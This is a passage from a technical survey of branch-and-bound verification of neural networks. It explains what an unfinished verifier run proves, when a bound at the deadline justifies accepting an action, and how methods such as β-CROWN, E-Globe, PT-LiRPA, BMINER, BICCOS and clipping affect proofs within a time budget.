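| 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

All four bounds are valid. The bound of 0.5 is exact, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 satisfy the condition and give this value. Setting β to 0 ignores the condition and gives the same result as CROWN, and a β that is too large gives a worse result. If 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ were a bound on the margin, the verifier could discard this subproblem with β = 0.5 but not with β = 0 or 0.25.

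In a deep network, each split ReLU has its own multiplier. When the backward pass reaches a split ReLU, β-CROWN adds the multiplier to the coefficient of that ReLU's input or subtracts it, depending on which side of the split it is bounding. The rest of the pass is unchanged, so for fixed multipliers the running time grows with network size at the same rate as CROWN's. The verifier then improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent, using 20 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It can stop before the ascent converges because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. With the best multipliers and slopes, and fixed ranges for the hidden units, the bound equals that of a linear program that includes all the split conditions.

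The multipliers also help with subproblems that contain no inputs, which can arise when splits contradict each other. The best possible lower bound for such a subproblem is infinite, and gradient ascent can keep raising the bound until it passes zero. If 20 steps are not enough, the empty subproblem stays on the list and may keep the overall bound low, but that bound stays valid. Plain CROWN cannot detect many of these cases, so the earlier verifier by Xu and colleagues needed a linear program to remain complete.

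β-CROWN can recompute the ranges of all the hidden units after every split, but Wang and colleagues found this too slow for their networks. They computed the ranges once at the start and then updated only the ranges of the ReLUs they split. This made the bound on each subproblem looser, but the verifier could process many more subproblems in the same time, which was better for most of the networks.

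They also tested how good the bound is when the search stops early. For 100 test images on each of two networks, they compared three minutes of β-CROWN with a method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of relaxation that needs more computation and took 178 minutes on average. β-CROWN had the tighter lower bound for every image. This is good evidence that an interrupted search can produce a useful bound, but it doesn't show how good the bound would be with a deadline of a second or less.

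### Upper bounds and the remaining gap

A lower bound alone gives little idea of how much work is left, so it helps to know the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds.

To prove the property, the verifier must raise the lower bound past zero, which may require closing only part of the gap. If the lower bound is −0.4 and the upper bound is 0.3, it must close at least 57% of the gap (0.4 out of 0.7). With the same lower bound and an upper bound of 0.01, it must close almost 98%, and the property may well be false. If the upper bound is 5, it must close only about 7%. But upper bounds come from the inputs the verifier has tried, and a better search might lower the 5 to 0.1. The gap is therefore more informative when the upper bound is close to the true minimum.

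*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) spends part of the budget finding such upper bounds. It describes each unstable ReLU with two non-negative numbers, p and q, such that z = p − q and pq = 0. At least one of them must be zero, so p equals max(0, z) and the equations describe the ReLU exactly. For example, if z is 2, p is 2 and q is 0; if z is −1.5, p is 0 and q is 1.5. A general-purpose solver then looks for the input with the smallest margin. It may find only a local minimum, but any solution corresponds to a real run of the network, so its margin is a valid upper bound. In practice the solver allows pq to be slightly above zero. Li, Kazi and colleagues put the effect on the bound below 0.00001, and running the network on the input would remove it.

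E-Globe combines this solver with lower bounds from β-CROWN. Because the solver is slower, it runs only once every several β-CROWN calculations. Starting each run from the previous solution made repeated solves 2 to 5 times faster in the case tested. The verifier also uses the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in each solution to help choose its next splits. The search stops when the lower bound is positive, the upper bound is negative, or the gap between them is at most a tolerance ε set by the user.

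One line of the published pseudocode would break this scheme by setting the overall lower bound to the largest of its current value and the two children's bounds. After the first split in the two-ReLU example, this would give 0.5 from the negative half alone, even if the other half contained a violation. The correct rule takes the smallest bound over all the leaves. The line may be a misprint, since the accompanying explanation says that the update uses all the remaining subproblems.

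The upper bounds were very close to the true minimum in the experiments. Li, Kazi and colleagues compared them with PGD, the usual gradient-based search for counterexamples, on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

| Largest change to an input value | Mean distance from true minimum, E-Globe | Mean distance from true minimum, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.204 |

They also report that PGD gave an upper bound for only 21 of the 100 images at the smaller size and 42 at the larger, since they count its bound as valid only when it finds a counterexample. This is wrong for the problem as they define it, because the margin at any input PGD tries is an upper bound on the worst-case margin, as Wang and colleagues also point out. PGD took an average of 0.002 seconds, whereas E-Globe's solver took up to 30 seconds on queries with fewer than about 180 unstable ReLUs. Even a one-second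 budget would allow hundreds of PGD attempts from different starting points, so a comparison with equal time could give quite different results.

There is much less evidence for the complete system, and it comes from a single difficult query that took an exact mixed-integer solver over 2,000 seconds. E-Globe found an upper bound near the true minimum early, and nearly all the later progress came from the lower bound. E-Globe's advantage over the exact solver grew as Li, Kazi and colleagues relaxed the tolerance from 0.01 to 1. The networks had only two hidden layers of 50 or 256 units each. On this evidence, spending more time on upper bounds can reveal a false property sooner and make the gap between the bounds more meaningful, but it does not directly help to prove a true property.

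### Why progress so far is a poor guide to finishing time

The overall bound is the minimum of the leaf bounds, so it cannot rise until the verifier has improved every leaf that shares the lowest value. It therefore often stays flat for a while, even when the verifier is settling subproblems steadily. In the two-ReLU example, the first split settled half of the inputs but left the bound unchanged.

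A larger example shows how badly this can mislead. Take ten copies of the two-ReLU network, each with its own pair of inputs, and let the margin be 20.5 minus the sum of all twenty ReLU outputs. The worst-case margin is again 0.5. Each copy contributes a relaxation gap of 1, so CROWN's first bound is −9.5. Resolving one copy takes two splits and produces three leaves, as before. The verifier then has to resolve the second copy separately in each of those three leaves, the third copy in each of nine, and so on. If it always works on the leaves with the lowest bounds and finishes one copy before starting another, the bound rises like this:

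| Splits completed | Overall lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −9.5 |
| 8 | −7.5 |
| 80 | −5.5 |
| 728 | −3.5 |
| 6,560 | −1.5 |
| 19,682 | −0.5 |
| 59,048 | 0.5 |

The bound covers 90% of the distance in the first third of the work, reaching −0.5. It stays there for the other two-thirds, until the final split covers the remaining 10%.

Processing subproblems in batches makes the early progress look even better. With batches of up to 1,024, all the open subproblems initially fit on the GPU at once, so the bound rises by 1 every two rounds. It climbs steadily from −9.5 to −2.5 in the first 14 rounds, and someone watching would expect a proof after 20. The list of open subproblems then outgrows the batch size, and the proof takes about 70 rounds.

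This example is artificial, and the joint constraints from the previous section would prove the property without any splits. In real networks, the ReLUs affect one another, so splitting one can fix the state of many others and suddenly end a long plateau. The current slope of the curve does not show whether a plateau will continue or end. Similarly, in the curves that Li, Kazi and colleagues published for their difficult query, the benefit of their rule for choosing splits over a standard one became clear only after about 200 rounds of splitting.

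Run times can vary widely across similar queries. In a 2021 experiment, Wang and colleagues gave β-CROWN one hour for each of 100 properties of the same network. It solved more than 90 within 10 seconds, but three were still unsolved after an hour. The average time was 118 seconds, and the three timeouts contributed 108 of those if each counted as a full hour. So a run that is still going after 10 seconds may need only a little longer, or it may not finish within the hour.

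### What the user gets at a timeout

A branch-and-bound verifier has a valid lower bound in memory when its time runs out, but it may not report it. The VNN-COMP answers "unknown" and "timeout" contain no bound. In E-Globe's design, an inconclusive run returns the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds. The gap alone doesn't determine the lower bound, because a gap of 0.7 could mean bounds of −0.4 and 0.3 or −0.69 and 0.01.

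In the Python interface to α,β-CROWN that Li and colleagues document, `verify()` returns a verdict, while `compute_bounds()` returns numerical bounds on the network's output. By default, `compute_bounds()` refines these bounds by branch and bound until it reaches a time limit of 360 seconds, but the user can set a shorter limit or a maximum number of iterations. With a maximum of one iteration, it skips the splitting and returns the plain CROWN bound. A user who wants a bound on the margin at the deadline should therefore add the margin to the network as its output and call `compute_bounds()`.

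The upper bound from `compute_bounds()` limits the largest margin in the set, not the worst-case margin, which is the smallest. In the two-ReLU example, the margin varies between 0.5 and 2.5 over the square, so perfect bounds would be 0.5 and 2.5. They differ by 2 even though the worst-case margin is known exactly. To find an upper bound on the worst-case margin, the user can call `minimize()`, which returns the smallest value it has found and the input that produces it.

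## What an unfinished run proves and when it justifies accepting an action

Suppose the budget runs out while some subproblems are still open, and the overall lower bound at that moment is L. The verifier has then proved that the worst-case margin is at least L, and nothing stronger. Whether this justifies an action depends on the acceptance threshold T, the value that the worst-case margin must exceed for the action to be safe. The rule is to accept if

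L > T

because the worst-case margin is at least L and therefore also above T. It makes no difference whether the search finished. More time might raise L, but a bound that already exceeds T needs no further support.

CROWN's first bound for the two-ReLU network was −0.5. If safety requires a margin above −1, this bound is enough, and the verifier can stop after one pass. The bound doesn't prove that the margin is above 0, even though the true worst case is 0.5.

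A threshold below zero gives a weaker property. In the strong-right query, T = 0 means that strong right must have the lowest score everywhere. With T = −1, another advisory may score lower, but by less than 1. A threshold above zero is stricter and leaves a margin for errors that the verification does not cover.

The user should put the threshold T into the query before the run starts. A branch-and-bound verifier normally discards a subproblem once its bound passes zero. With T = 0.2, it would discard a subproblem with a bound of 0.1 and might never reach the threshold. Subtracting T from the margin avoids this, because the new margin exceeds zero only when the original exceeds T. With T = −1, the first bound in the example becomes 0.5, and the run ends with a proof.

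### Smaller claims from the same run

When L is too low, the verifier may still have proved something useful. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which what was proved for one query also holds for a second query on the same network. The second query's input set and its set of unacceptable outputs must each lie inside the first's. If no input in the first query leads to an unacceptable output, then none in the second does either. The condition covers smaller regions, smaller perturbations and weaker properties. Counterexamples carry over in the opposite direction, from the second query to the first.

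After the first split of the two-ReLU network, the verifier has proved the property on the half of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Suppose sensor readings place the current input in the box with x₁ between −0.9 and −0.5 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. The largest sum in this box is −0.3, so the whole box lies in the proved half, and the margin there is at least 0.5. The user can accept the action even though the query for the full square is unfinished.

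In a deep network, the split condition may be on a hidden unit's input, so the user must bound that input over the small box to show that the box lies on the proved side. If the box overlaps several leaves of the search tree, the verifier must have proved all of them. Running a new query on the small box may be easier. In the example, interval propagation shows that both ReLUs are inactive there, so the margin is exactly 2.5, well above the 0.5 from the old run.

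A single inconclusive pass can still prove the property on part of the set. CROWN's bound of −0.5 is the minimum of the function 0.5 − x₁. This function is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so the pass has proved the property on three-quarters of the square. A program that stores only the minimum loses this partial proof.

The same function proves the property for all perturbations of size less than 0.5 around the centre of the square. Recomputing the bound for a perturbation size ε gives tighter lines around each ReLU and a bound of 2.5 − 3ε, which is positive for ε up to about 0.83. Both results hold whatever the outcome of the original query at ε = 1.

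Elsaleh and colleagues use this idea to search for the largest perturbation that cannot change an image's class. The search keeps the largest size it has proved safe and the smallest size for which it has a counterexample. If a query times out, neither number changes. When the total time runs out, the search returns both. In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, it narrowed the gap between the two sizes to 0.001 for only 160 images, or 185 when it reused work between queries. For the others, the proved size is still valid, though it may be well below the true limit.

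They treat timeouts just as cautiously when looking for a small set of pixels that is enough to fix a network's classification of a traffic sign. The procedure frees some pixels and uses the verifier to check whether the class could now change. If the check times out, the procedure acts as if the verifier had found a counterexample and keeps some of those pixels fixed. The final set may be larger than necessary, but it is still sufficient.

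An unfinished run can also prove part of a property. Suppose the verifier has shown that strong right always scores lower than clear of conflict, weak left and strong left, but times out on the comparison with weak right. The network can then advise only strong right or weak right in this box. That would be enough if the user needed only a right turn, but it does not prove the original property.

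### Conclusions that do not follow

Closing 90% of the subproblems does not justify accepting an action, because a counterexample may lie in the remaining 10%. Suppose the margin is 0.95 − x, with x between 0 and 1, and the verifier divides this range into ten equal pieces. It can close the nine pieces below 0.9, where the margin is at least 0.05, but the property is false because the margin is negative whenever x is above 0.95. A lemma in Gokavarapu (2025), *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, states the general rule that a problem has a counterexample exactly when at least one of its subproblems has one. The percentage also depends on how the verifier splits the problem. Dividing the range below 0.9 into 99 pieces instead of nine would raise it to 99% without proving anything new.

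A rising bound is no better as evidence. If the constant in the two-ReLU margin is 1.9 instead of 2.5, the worst-case margin is −0.1 and the property is false. Repeatedly halving the range of x₁ next to x₁ = 1 gives these bounds:

| Constant | Start | 1 split | 2 splits | 3 splits | 4 splits | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.17 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | −1.1 | −0.77 | −0.5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.1 |

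The bound rises by the same amount at each step in both rows, apart from rounding. Only the bound in the first row ever passes zero, and there is no way to predict this from the shape of the curve.

Failing to find a counterexample does not show that none exists. Let the margin be 1 − 2000·max(0, x − 0.999), again with x between 0 and 1. The margin is −1 at x = 1, but it is flat below x = 0.999, so a search that follows the slope has no direction to move in there. With 1,000 random starting points, there is a 37% chance that all of them fall in the flat part and the search finds nothing. Many cases also remain undecided for real networks. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 units, attacks left 842 of 1,000 images correctly classified. β-CROWN proved robustness for 699 of them, leaving 143 with neither a counterexample nor a proof.

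A user who lowers the threshold after seeing the bound can justify any action. With the constant of 1.9, CROWN's first bound is −1.1. If the user needs a margin above 0 but changes T to −1.2 at the deadline, the rule accepts an action that violates the real requirement at x₁ = 1. The margin is always above −1.2, but this is not evidence of safety when the requirement was a margin above 0. A user may have several thresholds, such as one for full speed and a lower one for half speed, as long as each is justified independently of the bound.

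Similar errors can affect summaries of many runs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limited branch and bound to 45 seconds per query and left timeouts out of its robustness statistics. The timeout rate in the main results was 1% to 1.6% on three image datasets and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task. If 100 queries gave 90 proofs of robustness and 5 timeouts, leaving out the timeouts would give a rate of 94.7%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 90% to 95%. The possible error is small here, but it grows with the timeout rate, and a user deciding whether to approve an action cannot leave out the difficult queries.

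### When proved volume is a probability

If the verifier has proved the property on 90% of the input set by volume, an input drawn uniformly from the set satisfies it with a probability of at least 90%. For any other distribution, the user has to add up the probabilities of the proved pieces instead of their volumes.

In the two-ReLU example, CROWN's first pass proves the property wherever x₁ is below 0.5. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the probability of a violation is therefore at most 25%. But if x₁ is always between 0.9 and 1 in practice, the proof covers none of the inputs that occur.

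The share of volume proved is especially misleading when there are many inputs. If a box has 100 inputs and the range of each is shrunk by 5%, the smaller box has only 0.6% of the original volume, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. A verifier could therefore prove the property over 99% of the volume and leave the entire inner box unproved, even though that box contains all but the largest perturbations.

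*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents a verifier for requirements stated as probabilities. The user supplies an input distribution, and the verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, then tightens them by splitting the input space. If it has proved pieces with a total probability of 0.9 safe and pieces with a total probability of 0.02 unsafe, the probability of a violation lies between 0.02 and 0.1. The bounds involve no sampling error, so they are certain for the given distribution at every stage of the run. On an ACAS Xu case study, the mean run time was 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method.

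The choice of input distribution still needs justification. A uniform distribution is a poor model of an attacker, who looks for the worst input. It can also be a poor model of a moving vehicle, whose successive states are close together. A vehicle that enters an unproved region may therefore stay there for many consecutive decisions.

### Why the user may watch a proved bound but not a sampled one

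A user may stop a verifier at any time and for any reason, including that the bound has just passed the threshold. The user may also extend the budget because the bound looks close, or run several sound verifiers and keep the highest bound. These choices don't weaken the result, because selecting a valid bound cannot make it false. If the bounds −0.5, −0.17 and 0.1 are all valid, the user can simply report 0.1.

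Each bound computed from random samples has some chance of being wrong. Suppose that chance is 1% and the user draws new samples whenever the bound is too low to accept the action. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one bound was wrong is 63%. A wrong bound is too high, so a user who stops at the first favourable result is more likely to stop on a wrong one.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of attempts. For a total error of 1% over at most 100 attempts, each attempt may have an error of only 0.01%. If the number of attempts has no limit, the user can allow 0.5% for the first, 0.25% for the second and keep halving, because the sum never exceeds 1%. The user has to fix this schedule before seeing any results.

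### PT-LiRPA, a bound with a confidence level

PT-LiRPA uses samples to get a higher bound than CROWN can prove (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*). To find the range of each hidden unit's input, it runs the network on random inputs drawn uniformly from the set and records the smallest and largest values. The rest of the calculation is the same as in CROWN or a related method.

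The sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the straight lines fit each ReLU more closely. In a small example by Marzari and colleagues, the output's true minimum is −33.0. CROWN gives a lower bound of −42, and PT-LiRPA gives −34.9. But if some input takes a hidden unit outside its sampled range, the lines may no longer enclose the ReLU there, and the final bound may be false.

Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees:

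- **For most inputs:** with probability at least ψ, the bound holds for at least a fraction R of inputs drawn uniformly from the set. With ψ = 0.99 and R = 0.999, up to one input in a thousand may break the bound by any amount, and there is a 1% chance that the proportion is higher.
- **For every input:** the verifier widens each sampled range by an allowance based on the gap between its most extreme samples. For a network with m neurons, the bound then holds for every input in the set with probability at least 1 − 2mp, where p is the permitted error at each end of a range. This relies on an assumption from extreme value theory about how the most extreme samples behave as their number grows.

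The guarantee for most inputs uses a formula that underestimates the number of samples needed. The formula gives a confidence of 1 − Rⁿ that the range from n samples covers a fraction R of a unit's values, which is correct for one end of the range but not for both. For example, with R = 0.5 it gives 50% confidence for a single sample, even though that sample's range has zero width and covers almost nothing. Covering both ends with R = 0.999 and 99% confidence takes about 6,600 samples for one unit instead of 4,600.

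The guarantee for every input has a more serious weakness, because random samples rarely come near the worst case when the input has many dimensions. For example, a hidden unit that adds up 784 pixel values, each between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of −784. The lowest sum among 350,000 uniform samples, the number used in most of the experiments, would typically be about −75. The allowance has to cover the rest of the range by extrapolation, but the samples contain almost no information about it. An attacker can easily reach it by pushing every pixel in the same direction.

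Even with two inputs, the allowance can be too small. In the example by Marzari and colleagues, sampling the output directly and adding the allowance gives a maximum of 18.83, but the true maximum is 18.89. They use this to explain why they combine sampling with linear bounds, whose looseness can compensate for such errors. In a test of a larger digit classifier on one image, the combined method's bounds contained the exact range for all ten outputs.

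The confidence level is also hard to reconcile with the reported ranges. In one set of tests, p was 0.01 and the allowance averaged 8% to 10% of the most extreme sampled value. But with p = 0.01, the guarantee 1 − 2mp falls to zero at 50 neurons. For 99% confidence in a network with 1,000 neurons, p must be 0.000005. The allowance is roughly proportional to 1/p, so it would be about 2,000 times as wide, or at least 160 times the sampled value, which would make the ranges useless. Marzari and colleagues state that their later experiments had an overall confidence of at least 99%, but this calculation is a reason to check how they set p before relying on that figure.

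In those experiments, α,β-CROWN left 2 of 72 queries undecided on one image benchmark and 6 of 24 on another. With PT-LiRPA, it declared all eight safe and took less than a third of the total time. On two other benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN had already solved every query, both versions reported the same numbers of safe and unsafe queries. These results are encouraging, but the eight new answers are unproven. Marzari and colleagues describe the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but going from certainty to 99% is a loss of 1%.

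Repeated sampling weakens the guarantee further. PT-LiRPA draws new samples for every subproblem in branch and bound, but its stated confidence for the whole run is still 1 − 2mp. Adding the error probabilities over N subproblems gives a confidence of only 1 − 2mpN. If each subproblem has 99% confidence, this bound falls to zero after 100 subproblems. The true error probability may be much smaller, but the argument for a single set of samples does not establish that.

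Marzari and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of samples until the allowance is small enough. But the procedure is most likely to stop when the two most extreme samples happen to lie close together, which is also when the allowance is too small. Doubling from 10,000 samples to 640,000 involves seven sample sizes, so each should use p/7 instead of p.

### Whether to act on a high-confidence bound

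Marzari and colleagues argue that proof can be too strict a standard. Formal verification rejects an entire region because of one bad input, however unlikely, and often fails to finish on large networks. They present sampling as a complement to proof that can provide useful information in those cases. A user could add that refusing an action also has risks. If stopping a vehicle in traffic causes an accident more often than the proposed action would, requiring a proof makes the system less safe.

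Boetius and colleagues take a stricter view and prefer guaranteed bounds to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. They report that their method compares favourably in speed with one that gives only a confidence interval, so giving up certainty does not always save time.

A confidence level that is adequate for one query can be far too low for a system that makes many. A controller that checks ten actions per second makes 36,000 queries an hour. At 99% confidence, as many as 360 of the bounds could be wrong each hour on average, though not every wrong bound would hide a violation. To keep the chance of any wrong bound below 1% per hour, each query would need an error probability below about 0.00003%. If a user tries sampling only after a proof has failed, the actions being checked may also be unsafe more often than usual.

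The argument for accepting some risk is sound when the user can estimate the risks of both accepting and refusing. PT-LiRPA's stated confidence is not yet a good enough estimate for this, because it depends on an extrapolation that can fail when there are many inputs, and it does not account for repeated sampling. A sampled bound therefore should not pass the same test as a proved one. The method of Boetius and colleagues is a better choice if the requirement is a probability under a known distribution and there is time to run the method.

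### From the state of the run to a decision

The table applies when the verifier is sound and the input set contains every input that could occur. If no row permits accepting the action, the system should use its fallback.

| State at the deadline | Permitted conclusion | Accept the action? |
|---|---|---|
| L > T, whether or not the search has finished | The worst-case margin is above T | Yes |
| Some input in the set has a margin at or below T | The requirement is false for the whole set | No, unless that input and all others outside a proved smaller region can be ruled out |
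| L ≤ T and no counterexample | The worst-case margin is at least L | No |
| L ≤ T, but L exceeds a lower threshold with its own justification | The weaker property holds | Only an action for which the weaker property is enough |
| Every input that could now occur lies in proved subproblems | The property holds for those inputs | Yes, for that smaller set |
| An earlier query proved a smaller perturbation size | The property holds up to that size | Yes, if the actual uncertainty is no larger |
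| Proved subproblems have probability q under a justified distribution | The probability of a violation is at most 1 − q | Only if the requirement permits that probability |
| A sampled bound is above T | The worst-case margin is above T with the stated confidence, if the assumptions hold and the error covers every attempt | Only if the requirement permits that error and there is evidence for the assumptions |
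| Most subproblems are closed, or the bound is rising | Nothing beyond the current value of L | No |
| No valid lower bound yet | Nothing about the worst case | No |

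## Getting more proofs finished within the budget

A user who cannot extend the deadline can change the order in which the verifier handles subproblems, discard more of them at once, reuse results from earlier queries, or train a network that is easier to verify. Each method helps on some queries and wastes time on others.

### Which subproblem to split next

If a property is true, the verifier has to prove every leaf, and Zhou, Brix and colleagues note that in ordinary branch and bound the order of the search does not affect the total run time. The order matters when the property is false, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. It also matters when time runs out, because the overall bound depends on which leaves the verifier has already improved.

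ABONN, the method that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, looks for counterexamples first. It gives each open subproblem the score

score = λ × (number of splits)/K + (1 − λ) × p/p_min

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the subproblem's lower bound and p_min is the lowest bound. After many splits a bound contains less approximation error, so one that is still very negative suggests a real violation. Starting from the whole problem, ABONN repeatedly moves to the child with the higher score, after adding a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs.

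*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier called Oliva that uses a similar score. Its greedy version always picks the child with the higher score. A second version uses simulated annealing, sometimes picking a child at random but doing so less often as the search goes on.

Both teams tested networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), allowing 1,000 seconds per query on an eight-core processor. The table counts queries solved by proof or counterexample.

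| Method tested | Queries | Plain branch and bound | α,β-CROWN | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN | 552 | 230 | 249 | 397 |
| Oliva, greedy | 690 | 276 | 307 | 539 |
| Oliva, simulated annealing | 690 | 276 | 307 | 510 |

The gains are large but come mainly from false properties. On true ones, Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva performed about as well as plain branch and bound. Fukuda and colleagues found the same for ABONN on a small digit network. On one CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was also faster at proofs, perhaps because the new search order happened to lead to better choices of which ReLU to split. On the two digit networks together, ABONN solved 149 queries, compared with 154 for plain branch and bound.

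When a usable bound is needed at the deadline, the best leaf to split is the one with the lowest bound, since that leaf sets the overall bound. The greedy version of Oliva comes close to this rule, and follows it exactly when λ = 0. At the published setting of λ = 0.5, one extra split changes the score as much as a bound change of p_min/K. On a network with K = 6,756 ReLUs, that is about 0.015% of p_min, so the number of splits does little more than break ties. ABONN's bonus and Oliva's random choices depart further from the rule, since they are designed to spend time on leaves that don't have the lowest bound. Neither team reports the bound held at a timeout, so how much this loosens the bound is unknown.

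### Skipping steps on the way down

BMINER saves time by computing bounds after only some splits. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that bounds usually rise along a path from the whole problem to a leaf, so finding the first proved subproblem on a path is like finding the first positive number in a sorted list.

Suppose that subproblem comes after 20 splits. Ordinary branch and bound computes 21 bounds to reach it, including the one for the whole problem. BMINER's exponential version tries 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 splits, then narrows the range by trying 24, 20, 18 and 19, so it computes 11 bounds. A second version extrapolates from the bounds it already has. If the bound is −10 at the start and −7.5 after 5 splits, a straight line through the two reaches zero at 20 splits, so the verifier tries 20 next. In both versions,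 the verifier must then prove the opposite case of each split along the path.

A child's bound can be lower than its parent's, because gradient ascent may find worse slopes for the child. In trees recorded from α,β-CROWN, the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of paths on four of the networks, but along only 72% on the fifth. A fall can slow BMINER down but cannot make a proof invalid.

Ren and colleagues ran 500 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds and counted proofs and refutations separately:

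| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
| BMINER, exponential | 366 | 8 | 374 |
| BMINER, extrapolating | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva refuted 37 more properties than α,β-CROWN but proved 80 fewer. Search order may not explain the whole difference, because the two verifiers also compute their bounds differently. Anyone who needs proofs to accept actions should compare verifiers by how many properties they prove, rather than by a total that also counts refutations.

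The extrapolating version of BMINER proved nine more properties than α,β-CROWN and cut the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. The exponential version cut it by about 4%. BMINER gains little when most paths are short, and overshooting made it 16.7% slower in the worst case.

Skipping can also weaken the partial bound. After a jump of 20 splits, the 20 opposite cases have no bounds of their own, so they use the bound of the nearest subproblem above them that has one. If the nearest bound is the one for the original problem, the overall bound stays at its starting value until the verifier has returned to all 20 cases. BMINER is therefore better suited to users who need a finished proof than to users who can act on an unfinished run.

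### Cuts learned from proved subproblems

When ordinary branch and bound proves a leaf, it discards it and learns nothing about the others. BICCOS, the method of Zhou, Brix and colleagues, turns the proved leaf into a constraint for the rest of the search. Suppose a leaf in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive has a positive bound. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active. With z equal to 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, this becomes

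z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear constraint that tightens the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. It removes only inputs that the verifier has proved acceptable, so a negative bound computed with cuts is still valid for the whole input set. If the bound is positive, the margin on the removed inputs may be smaller than the bound.

This cut is useless in the tree that produced it, because every other leaf differs from the proved one in at least one split and so already has ReLU 1 or ReLU 3 active. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by removing the splits that contributed least to the bound and computing the bound again. If ReLU 3 being inactive is enough for a proof, the cut becomes z₃ = 1, which fixes ReLU 3 as active in every other branch. BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, because a cut from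 one tree can be useful in another. It then visits the subproblems with the fewest splits first, since they produce the shortest cuts. The order of the search therefore affects the total run time when cuts are used, unlike in ordinary branch and bound.

On cifar100, a competition benchmark with large image classifiers, BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 119 to 125, out of 168 queries that attacks had failed to refute. On tinyimagenet, another such benchmark, it raised the number from 135 to 140 out of 157. Results on the smaller networks of the oval22 benchmark show where the gains came from. β-CROWN proved 20 of 30 properties, BICCOS's own cuts raised this to 22, and adding the extra trees lowered it to 21. Cuts from a general-purpose integer solver gave 25 proofs without BICCOS and 26 with it. On the large networks, that solver proved no more than β-CROWN did.

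Cuts help little when a proof depends on many ReLUs at once. In the earlier example with ten copies of the two-ReLU network, dropping all the splits in any one copy lowers a leaf's bound from 0.5 to −0.5. Every cut must therefore involve at least ten ReLUs, so it excludes only a tiny part of the search.

### Clipping away the inputs already proved

CROWN's first pass on the two-ReLU network was inconclusive, but it did prove the property wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use such partial proofs to shrink the problem. Only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remain, and on that smaller box each ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. A second CROWN pass gives

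margin ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x₁

which is at least 0.1. The verifier has proved the property in two passes without splitting anything. The 0.1 applies only to the remaining box, however. Just below x₁ = 0.5, the first pass proved no more than that the margin is positive. This is another reason to put the acceptance threshold into the query before the run.

Relaxed clipping replaces the unproved region with the smallest box around it, using a simple formula to find the box's range for each input. It does not help when a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 cuts a square input region in half along its diagonal, because the smallest box around that half is the whole square.

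Complete clipping uses such a condition directly when it recomputes the ranges of hidden units, with the same kind of multiplier as β-CROWN. With a single condition, it needs no gradient ascent. The best multiplier is always either zero or a value that makes an input's coefficient zero, so the verifier only has to sort those values. These are 1 and 0.5 in the earlier example with coefficients 1 − β and 0.5 − β, and both give the exact bound. With several conditions, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver that Zhou, Chavez and colleagues stopped after ten iterations.

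They tested clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits inputs:

| Benchmark and method | Subproblems | Time on proved queries | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (lsnc), no clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 40 |
| Relaxed clipping | 66.4 million | 98 s | 40 |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 40 |
| ACAS Xu, no clipping | 7.2 million | 281 s | 138 |
| Relaxed clipping | 2.6 million | 150 s | 139 |
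| Complete clipping | 1.5 million | 169 s | 139 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys), no clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 194 |
| Relaxed clipping | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 194 |
| Complete clipping | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 194 |

The relaxed rows use the variant that clips after each split. On the stability benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%, and it finished no additional proofs. On nn4sys, it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping. The rows without clipping are marked as results from the 2024 competition, so their times may reflect different hardware.

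On harder queries, complete clipping was worth the extra computation. For one property of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours and complete clipping in 22.

For image classifiers, where the verifier splits ReLUs, clipping did produce more proofs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues reran β-CROWN and BICCOS on their own hardware and added complete clipping to each:

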